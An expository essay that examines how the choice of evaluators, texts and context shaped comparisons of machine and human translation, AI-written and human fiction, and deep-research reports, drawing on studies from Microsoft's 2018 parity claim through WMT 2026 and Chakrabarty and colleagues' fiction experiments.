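In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Other researchers then collected new judgements of the same translations, using different judges and a different selection of texts, and these judges rated the human translations higher. Since the translations were the same, the different result must have come from the changes to the evaluation.

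### What Microsoft measured

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined a system as having reached human parity if people's scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same sentences. The sentences came from the 2017 news test of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

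| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best new system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human correction of Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point gap between Microsoft's new system and the new human translation was not significant, and both scored significantly higher than everything else in the table.

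To guard against error, Hassan and colleagues ran the evaluation three times on the same sentences and once on each of three other random samples. They also planted damaged translations to catch workers who were not paying attention. They warned that the result might not hold for other subjects or languages.

Repeating the evaluation reduces the risk of a chance result, but it cannot reveal weaknesses shared by every round, and every round used crowd workers, isolated sentences and the same kind of source text. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that two translations are equally good, because evaluators who cannot see a difference will produce the same result.

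### Professional translators instead of crowd workers

Later in 2018, Antonio Toral and three colleagues had five people rank the new human translation against Microsoft's and Google's. Two were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for 299 sentences from 41 articles originally written in Chinese. A statistical model turned the rankings into one score for each translation, where higher is better.

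| Evaluators | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The professionals rated the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's, but the researchers did not. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against the researchers' 0.13, although both figures are low.

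The researchers could tell a good system from a poor one, but had more trouble telling a good system from a human translator. The gap they found between Microsoft and Google was 69% of the gap the professionals found, while their gap between the human translation and Microsoft was only 37% of the professionals'. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this, because it should shrink both gaps by a similar proportion. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues think that people who are not translators overlook nuances, such as a word that is plausible but slightly wrong.

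Five people are too few to settle the matter. Finding a significant preference in one group but not in the other also does not show that the groups differ. None of the five was a crowd worker, so the experiment did not test the kind of evaluator Microsoft had used.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to choose between the human translation and Microsoft's, without knowing which was which. Four saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the two translations and chose the one in better English. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles.

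| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Which is more accurate? | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Which is better English? | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professional translators showed no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, though they leaned slightly towards the machine translation. They significantly preferred the human translation when they read whole articles.

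Some translation errors are noticeable only when reading a whole article. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another article, a Hong Kong festival was the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English has no particular reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

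Expertise therefore helped only when the translators could see the evidence they needed. The professionals in Toral's experiment did find a difference even though they ranked one sentence at a time, possibly because they went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences.

There were two reasons to evaluate isolated sentences. The articles averaged about eight sentences, so collecting the same number of judgements on whole articles takes roughly eight times as much work. Also, when every competing system translates one sentence at a time, any consistency between sentences is mostly luck. The second reason does not apply to a comparison with human translators, who read the whole article before choosing a name for the app.

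### Chinese originals instead of translations into Chinese

About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the WMT test were originally written in English. WMT had them translated into Chinese, and the systems then translated them back. Translated text, known as "translationese", tends to be simpler, more explicit and more uniform than original writing. In samples of equal length, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues found that the vocabulary of the original Chinese was 13% more varied than that of the translated Chinese.

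Toral's five evaluators ranked translations of original Chinese and of Chinese that had been translated from English. For original Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For Chinese translated from English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that was not significant. The translated text had simpler sentences, which gave the system fewer chances to make mistakes. In the rating model, this is a system×case interaction, and filling half the test with translated text narrowed the human lead. People who need a Chinese newspaper in English mostly want articles written in Chinese, so the results for original Chinese are a better guide for them.

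### Which human?

A finding of human parity also depends on which human translations the system is compared with. Microsoft had ordered new translations because WMT's own were poor, and its system scored about seven points higher than WMT's translations. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered another set from a different agency, which had an editor polish the English. Professional translators still preferred the English in this version to that in Microsoft's, by 61% to 18% on whole articles, but they had no significant preference on accuracy.

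The polishing seems to have removed some of the meaning. One of the researchers, a bilingual speaker, checked 150 sentences from each translation without knowing its source, and found at least one error in 81 sentences of the human translation that Microsoft had ordered, 103 of the polished one and 118 of the machine translation. The polished translation left out part of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine translation. A company that wanted to claim parity in accuracy could have done so by using the second agency's translation for the comparison.

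Läubli, Castilho and colleagues made five recommendations for comparing machines with human translators:

- Use professional translators as evaluators.
- Have them judge whole documents.
- Ask about fluency as well as accuracy.
- Avoid human translations that an editor has heavily revised for fluency.
- Use texts originally written in the source language.

Most of the changes to the test made it more like the real use of a translation, and the blind error count favoured the same human translation as the rankings did. Both points weaken the objection that researchers who already believed in human superiority kept changing the test until humans won, although Läubli, Sennrich and Volk say they assumed human translation was still better. The evidence was narrow, since it came from a few evaluators, one language pair and only news.

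WMT's 2019 evaluation provided some support from another language. A year earlier, an English–Czech system had significantly outscored the human translation, although the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 they used only texts originally written in English and gave evaluators more context, and the human translation was significantly better than the same system. The human translation led by 11–22% when evaluators scored short segments without context, and by 39% when they scored whole documents.

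### Marking errors

Evaluators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects, mark each error and record its type and severity. The score is then calculated from these errors using a fixed set of weights. The marked errors show what the evaluator noticed, which a score from 0 to 100 alone does not.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. A segment, usually about a sentence, gets 25 points if it is too garbled to identify individual errors. Evaluators otherwise mark at most five errors per segment, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25.

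In this invented example, a German sentence means "The museum will close on Monday for repairs, the director said." A system translates it as "The museum will close on Sunday for repairing works , the director said."

| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunday" instead of "Monday" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "repairing works" instead of "repairs" | Style | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the comma | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
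| Total | | | 6.1 |

If a second evaluator overlooks "repairing works" and gives 5.1, the segment's score is the average, 5.6. A reader who has only the English would notice the clumsy phrase and the stray space, together worth 1.1 points, but would miss the wrong day.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. A law firm might want a much higher weight. The scheme also gives no extra credit for an unusually good translation.

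### How professionals and crowds ranked the same systems

Freitag and colleagues, who worked at Google, applied MQM to translations from WMT's 2020 competition. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors with the whole document in view. To separate the effect of the evaluators from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals score the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. These are the ranks of some of the ten Chinese–English translations:

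| Translation | WMT's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of the nine they rated, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine. The two middle columns use the same scale and differ mainly in who did the scoring. However, the crowd gave only one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, so some of the crowd's disagreement with the professionals may be noise. The crowd's average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, a narrow range on which to base a ranking.

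Crowd workers may also prefer literal translations, because these are easier to check against the source. One English–German entry was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Crowd workers ranked it fifth of ten, but professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation.

The professionals also varied in severity. In Chinese–English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50, a bigger gap than between the best human translation (3.43) and the best machine translation (5.03). However, each professional marked all ten translations of their documents, so differences in severity mostly cancelled out, as the rating model predicts.

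Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, often by comparing them with a human one. Almost all the metrics matched the professionals' MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did, but only among machine translations. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average metric scored 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. With human translations included, these figures fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the metrics did not rate the human translations as far above the machine ones as the professionals did.

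### Why earlier studies had trusted the crowd

These results seem to contradict earlier research. In 2009, Chris Callison-Burch found that the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of experts. Yvette Graham and colleagues concluded in 2017 that, with proper quality control, the crowd alone could evaluate translation systems.

But the "experts" in those comparisons were mostly computational linguists who built translation systems, not necessarily translators. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues would class them as non-experts. The studies showed that two groups of non-translators agreed with each other, but not whether either group would agree with professional translators.

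Graham and colleagues also used translations from much weaker systems. These dated from 2012, when many errors were obvious to anyone who knew both languages. Crowd workers can still detect large differences, and Microsoft's crowd workers scored its new system about 15 points higher than Google Translate. The method was good enough in 2012, but crowd workers became unreliable as systems improved and the remaining errors took a translator to spot.

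### WMT in 2025

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, deliberately chose difficult texts. For news, social media posts and speech, they used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. They then gave evaluators the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Both steps make it easier to tell strong systems apart, but they also make the test material less representative.

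All the source texts were originals, and evaluators saw them in the context of the document. For most languages they used Error Span Annotation, which is related to MQM but simpler. The evaluator marks major and minor errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

The human translation was in the top group, meaning no system was significantly better, for only six of the 15 language pairs that included one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and equalled or beat the human translation in ten of them. Human translations were clearly better in some languages, such as Icelandic, where they scored 87.5 against 77.6 for the best system. In Maasai, the human translation scored below 10, and Gemini's was equally unusable.

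WMT only partly followed the recommendation to use professional translators, and the results differ sharply depending on who judged. Professional translators, along with some linguists, evaluated six of the language pairs that had a human translation, and the human translation was in the top group for five. Well-rated bilingual crowd workers, or a mix of linguists, researchers and students from one university, evaluated the other nine, and the human translation was in the top group for only one, Egyptian Arabic. This pattern is what one would expect from the earlier studies, but the groups judged different languages and translations from different agencies, so it may have another cause.

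Professional evaluators sometimes rate machines above humans, however. In English–Chinese, professional translators and linguists scored ten systems higher than the human translation, most of them significantly. This counts against the suspicion that the stricter rules were a way of making sure humans won. But the systems outscored only one agency's work, and Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's human translations do not go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation would.

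A second look at the Serbian results showed how much can depend on the evaluators. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. When a translation was in the Latin alphabet, some evaluators marked every word as an error, but the scores they gave ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents, also giving credit for exceptionally idiomatic passages. A system from the middle of the official ranking had the most of these passages, more than the human translator, but also a fairly high number of errors. Gemini still came out ahead of the human translation.

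Surprisingly, fiction got the highest scores. The fiction texts had not been selected for difficulty, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that evaluating translations by marking their errors may favour those that have no mistakes but have lost the author's voice.

Automatic metrics did less well than in 2021. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also judged, but the human judges placed it well below the best systems in several of those pairs. Its developers had used similar metrics as a training signal, so it may have learned to produce translations that score too highly on such metrics.

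### WMT in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system in its 2026 competition except obviously broken ones, without first using automatic scores to drop weaker entries. To keep this affordable, evaluators would see weaker systems less and less often as results came in. The organisers also planned "contrastive" evaluation, which compares systems on the same text. They added instructions to each text, such as a request for a formal tone, and ignoring an instruction counts as a translation error.

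The older test sets had become too easy for the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a widely used set based on WMT's 2024 test as mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 one.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2026 human judgements for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of the 44 entries. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's output, ranked eighth when every judged segment counted equally and second when every document did. Each spoken document was a single segment, whereas a software document could contain as many as 37. In the sample that Kanojia and colleagues examined, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents, so averaging by document gave speech much more weight.

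Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, so the overall ranks are based on averages over different texts. Kanojia and colleagues also compared their own entry, which picked the most promising of several models' translations for each document, with human translation from scratch on identical segments. The entry scored 14.3 points lower on speech and 3.6 points lower on everything else, with no detectable difference on software. These gaps probably exaggerate the human lead over the best models, because the entry often picked a weaker model's translation. The models also translated speech from automatic transcripts, while the evaluators watched the original videos.

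*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that gave human post-editing an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs and human translation from scratch 13.3. The paper suggests that translations from scratch may be less polished, or that the judge may penalise translators for departing from the structure of the original. The human evaluators' high scores for translation from scratch make the second explanation more likely. If it is right, the judge favours literal translation, as Freitag and colleagues suspected crowd workers did.

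## Literary prose judged by trained writers and by general readers

When trained writers and general readers disagree about a piece of fiction, they can't settle the matter by checking it against a source text, the way a translator can show a crowd worker that a translation has the wrong day or omits a clause.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field. Each writer received 20 extracts from a well-known author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage the author had published. The writer then had to write that passage as the author might have, in at most 450 words. The 50 authors included Han Kang,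 Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway, and three writers imitated each.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete books. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into prose. They left out the passage that the model would later have to imitate.

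The 28 writers then judged excerpts, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific, a crowdworking platform. Both groups saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In another they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Three trained readers and 19 or 21 general readers judged each pair on each question, making 10,920 judgements in all. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

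| AI system | Quality: trained readers | Quality: general readers | Style: trained readers | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours AI. For quality, the odds ratio for prompted models was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. After fine-tuning, the ratios rose to 1.87 and 5.42 respectively.

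These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. The analysis counts each judgement twice, once for each excerpt, and divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For example, trained readers chose the fine-tuned excerpt 57.8% of the time, so the ordinary odds were 0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37. Squaring that gives 1.88, which matches the reported 1.87 apart from rounding.

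In 100 comparisons, trained readers would choose a prompted model's excerpt about 27 times and general readers about 57 times. After fine-tuning, trained readers would choose the AI excerpt 58 times and general readers 70 times. The paper reports that trained readers had a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over prompted text, but they chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

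Trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on prompted text. This is a system×evaluator interaction, meaning that the preference between AI and human prose depended on who was judging. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the choice of passages cannot explain the disagreement, and chance would almost never produce a difference this large (p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose, but general readers preferred it by a wider margin, so a smaller interaction remained.

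The groups also disagreed about the AI models. Trained readers chose Claude's excerpts more than twice as often as GPT-4o's. General readers chose the two about equally often, so a company that consulted only them would have seen no reason to prefer Claude.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges and counted each pair once, by majority vote. Counting this way made the trained readers look more decisive. The human excerpt won 82.7% of their prompted pairs, compared with 73% of their individual judgements. After fine-tuning, the AI won 62.2% of pairs among trained readers and 68.9% among lay judges. The difference between the groups was not significant here, but it was in the analysis with 516 general readers.

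### How far readers agreed

With prompted models, agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%.

The low figure does not mean that general readers chose at random. If every one of them had a 57% chance of choosing the AI excerpt whichever pair they saw, kappa would be about zero, but the group's preference for AI would still be real. There were also many more general readers per pair. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* evaluators from *r*, the typical correlation between two of them:

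reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Using kappa as a rough substitute for *r* gives a reliability of 0.68 for three trained readers and 0.62 for 19 general readers. A second group of 19 general readers would therefore probably reproduce the first group's verdicts about as well as a second panel of three trained readers would reproduce the first panel's.

After fine-tuning, agreement among the trained readers rose to a kappa of 0.67, although they preferred AI only 58% of the time overall. They mostly agreed on individual pairs, with AI clearly winning some and clearly losing others, so their verdict depended on the case more than the average suggests.

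### Clichés and other marks of AI prose

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that, when explaining their choices, lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what a character's actions revealed. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

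The lay judges followed the evaluation form, which listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria and described fluency as "natural and smooth writing". The form did not mention originality or voice. Trained readers applied those criteria anyway, so some of the disagreement may come from how each group understood "quality".

Trained readers and a lay judge disagreed about an AI imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. In the passage, a man comes out to his family and colleagues by email and is almost disappointed when nobody minds. The prompted GPT-4o version compared the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them criticized that simile. The fine-tuned model's version was cruder and funnier, and all three preferred it to the same human excerpt, with two praising its narrative voice. A lay judge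 preferred the human excerpt to the fine-tuned version, which was "hard to grasp at first". The trained readers and the lay judge each gave reasons typical of their group.

Chakrabarty and colleagues propose that trained readers penalise clichés and other marks of AI prose, and that fine-tuning removes these marks. To test this, they used Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, the statistical model predicts that trained readers would choose an excerpt with a low Pangram score (0.1) 69% of the time and one with a high score (0.9) 31% of the time. For general readers the figures are 44% and 56%, a slight preference for excerpts that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written.

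The researchers also measured what share of each excerpt's words belonged to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, and two of the researchers independently checked the list. The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection could be explained by style. Among trained readers, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link, and three stylistic measures together accounted for 25.4%.

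Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the trained readers' verdict reversed because fine-tuning removed these quirks. This explanation is plausible and fits the reasons the readers gave, but the analysis is too weak to establish it. Pangram separated prompted AI text from human text almost perfectly, so finding that trained readers reject text with a high Pangram score is nearly the same as finding that they prefer the human excerpt. The researchers also did not vary the clichés while keeping everything else the same. Excerpts with many clichés may also be sentimental or explain too much, and trained readers complained about both.

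After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only 1.3% of the link, indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence about whether readers had stopped minding clichés, because Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, leaving hardly any link to explain. General readers also chose GPT-4o more often after fine-tuning, although they had not penalised the marks of AI before, so fine-tuning probably improved the prose in other ways as well. A more direct test would be to have an editor remove only the clichés from the prompted excerpts and ask new trained readers to judge them.

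Trained readers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked excerpts down for it. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and revealed that they had sometimes preferred AI text, one was "pretty horrified", having expected to be better at telling the difference. Someone who suspects that AI wrote an excerpt may reject it on principle, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a reader did this or disliked the prose.

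### Thirty excerpts and a panel of competitors

The fine-tuned results are based on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human ones. The 2,160 quality judgements measure readers' opinions of these excerpts precisely, but are a less certain guide to what they would think of others. The confidence intervals account for differences between readers, but not for chance variation in the excerpts the models produced. Chakrabarty and colleagues had planned a statistical model that accounted for both readers and prompts, but dropped it because it often failed to produce a stable answer. They report that it gave similar estimates when it did work. Because trained readers' verdicts varied so much between pairs, another 30 excerpts could plausibly have turned their 58% into an even split, though the general readers' 70% is less likely to have changed that much.

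The share of readers who preferred the AI excerpt for quality also varied by author, from 49% for imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. It was above half for 28 of the 30 authors. However, general readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so these figures mostly reflect their taste. Tulathimutte's style was the hardest to copy. Only 18% of readers thought the AI excerpt came closer to it, although 56% thought the AI excerpt was better written.

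The conditions favoured the fine-tuned models in some respects. The models had trained on an author's complete books, while the human writers received 20 extracts. However, the writers could choose whom to imitate and may have known the books already. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. At least one of the published human excerpts still has a spelling mistake ("fanatasizing").

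Imitation is also only part of a novelist's work. The summaries supplied the events and characters, so neither the AI nor the human writers had to invent them. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that choosing words, syntax and a narrative voice still takes creative judgement. That is true, but a writer with a gift for plot could not show it in this task. The AI was also compared only with early-career writers imitating Han Kang or Rushdie. Nobody compared it with the novelists' own passages, partly because readers might have recognised them.

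Using the competing writers as judges is a weakness because they had similar training, knew what the task demanded, and may have recognised and favoured their peers' habits in the prompted condition. Loyalty alone is unlikely to explain their votes, since they chose the fine-tuned AI over their peers more often than not. But all 28 lived in the United States and were aged between 25 and 35, so their agreement may partly reflect the taste of American writing programmes at a particular time. A panel of editors, critics or older novelists would help to test this.

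### What longer works might change

Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for using short excerpts. A writer has to sustain voice and style at any length, so a page is a fair sample of both, and the models could not yet write a coherent long narrative unaided. However, readers cannot judge from a page whether a plot is coherent, a character changes convincingly or an ending works. As with translated articles, some faults appear only in longer texts, and a novel has far more room for them. The fine-tuned models learned from passages of 250 to 650 words, which would have taught them little about the structure of a book.

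Length could also change the general readers' verdict. They may enjoy a striking comparison on a single page but tire of finding one on every page of a long book, and so come to share the trained readers' complaint. But clear and easy prose may matter even more to someone deciding whether to finish a long book. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but researchers could do so by giving both groups complete stories and recording who stops reading, and where.

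### Other comparisons of human and AI fiction

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students preferred AI texts 57.6% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of literary experts 13% and 2%. Expertise may not explain all of this decline, because the texts also varied. The business students compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers, while the experts who preferred AI texts 2% of the time compared stories by early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. General readers might also have preferred the magazine's stories.

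Marco and colleagues also measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variety of topics, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions. Readability and sentence structure mattered more in the group that included most lay readers, while themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone mattered more in the group that included most experts. The method used no information about the readers' expertise, which makes the match impressive. But different groups had read different texts, so the features that best predicted their choices may partly reflect which texts they read. Chakrabarty's experiment avoids this problem by showing both groups the same pairs.

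*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested newer models and found little difference in creativity between human and AI stories. In the study, 115 volunteers rated 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a five-point scale, creativity averaged 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones, which was not a significant difference. The volunteers rated the AI stories significantly higher for elaboration and for authenticity, meaning a genuine and personal voice.

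The human stories came from forum users, so this near-tie does not show that newer models have caught up with trained writers. The volunteers included professors and researchers, but Tutone and colleagues did not record who had literary training, so nobody can check whether trained readers disagreed with the rest. Readers could choose an Italian version of each story, and 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so many readers may have judged them in an AI's wording.

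### Craft or audience

One argument for treating trained writers as the standard is that they have read widely enough to recognise clichés. A reader who meets a cliché for the first time may find it beautiful, but the pleasure is likely to fade as the phrase turns up in book after book. On this view, trained writers have reached a verdict that other people would share if they read more. They can also point to the words that led them to it, and they agree with each other far more often than general readers do. Their support for the fine-tuned AI makes their earlier rejection of prompted AI more credible, because it shows they were willing to choose AI prose when they thought it was better.

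The argument for relying on general readers is that most fiction is written for them. Readers know whether they enjoyed a page, and it is not obvious why a trained writer should overrule them. There is no error count for literary merit to support the experts' ranking, as there was for translation. Trained writers who attended similar programmes may agree only because the programmes teach similar preferences. Marco and colleagues also doubt that there is a universal standard of good writing.

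Both arguments have a weak point that evidence could address. If trained readers are ahead of everyone else, general readers who read a lot of AI fiction should come to dislike what trained readers dislike now. Researchers could test this by following the same people over time. The appeal to the audience depends on studying the right audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, but recruited them by education, country of birth and record on the platform, not by what they read. People who buy Marilynne Robinson's novels may have tastes closer to the MFA writers'.

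Chakrabarty and colleagues report that in a blind quiz *The New York Times* ran in 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. This supports the finding that AI prose can appeal to a broad public, though people who take a newspaper quiz about AI are not a random sample of book buyers.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate very short fiction in Spanish and recommends combining expert criticism with the responses of a wider audience. This is sensible if the two sets of results stay separate.

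A literary magazine's editor has good reason to trust the trained readers, because their criteria are close to the editor's own. American copyright law considers how copying affects the market for the original work, so a court needs to know what buyers of the original author's books would choose. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that blinded judgements provide only part of that information, because buyers may also know that AI wrote a book and how much less it costs.

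## Research reports judged by people who know the field and people who know the question

Research reports make claims that are true or false, so disagreements about them should be easier to settle than disagreements about fiction, but finding someone who knows enough is difficult. "Deep research" systems answer a question by searching for papers and writing a long report with citations. A person with a doctorate in computer science may still know little about the exact problem a computer science report covers. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Jena Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI asked a small group of people to judge reports on questions close to their field and on questions the judges had written themselves.

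### Three ways of assigning questions

Hwang and colleagues wanted to know how well an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (since superseded), matched human opinion. The judge's score for a report is the average of four measures:

- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany
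- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The five human evaluators came from the freelancing site Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an evaluator read reports from three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded three pairwise comparisons, and Hwang and colleagues counted how often the LLM judge's scores gave the same result.

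In the random setting, evaluators received questions regardless of specialty, and two people ranked the reports for each of 200 questions. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists sorted unused questions as within, near or outside their expertise, and each judged the reports for five questions from the first two groups. In the deep-expert setting, each of the five evaluators wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. In the near- and deep-expert settings, evaluators also rated each report on the four measures before awarding medals, so each question took about 90 minutes instead of 45 to 50.

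| Agreement with the LLM judge on | Near-experts | Deep-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for a near-expert but not yet for a deep-expert. Relevance is the exception, because deep-experts agreed with the judge more often than near-experts did. However, the rank correlation between human and LLM relevance ratings was similar for both groups (0.26 for near-experts and 0.23 for deep-experts), so some of the extra agreement may consist of matching ties.

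In a follow-up, the evaluators reconsidered 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep-experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. A near-expert might switch because the judge pointed out something new, or because they don't know enough to resist a plausible argument. The follow-up doesn't show which reason applies, because nobody established which answers were right.

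### Expertise or different questions?

The differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The judge matched near-experts' overall preference in 39 of 60 comparisons and deep-experts' in 43 of 75. If all the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 24 percentage points lower with deep-experts to about 9 points higher. The interval for relevance also includes zero. The true uncertainty is greater, because the comparisons came in threes from the same evaluator and question.

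Agreement was lowest, at 51.6%, in the random setting, where the evaluators presumably knew least about the questions, so it also did not fall steadily as knowledge increased. This may be because evaluators in the other settings had just rated every report on the judge's four measures and therefore gave those measures more weight.

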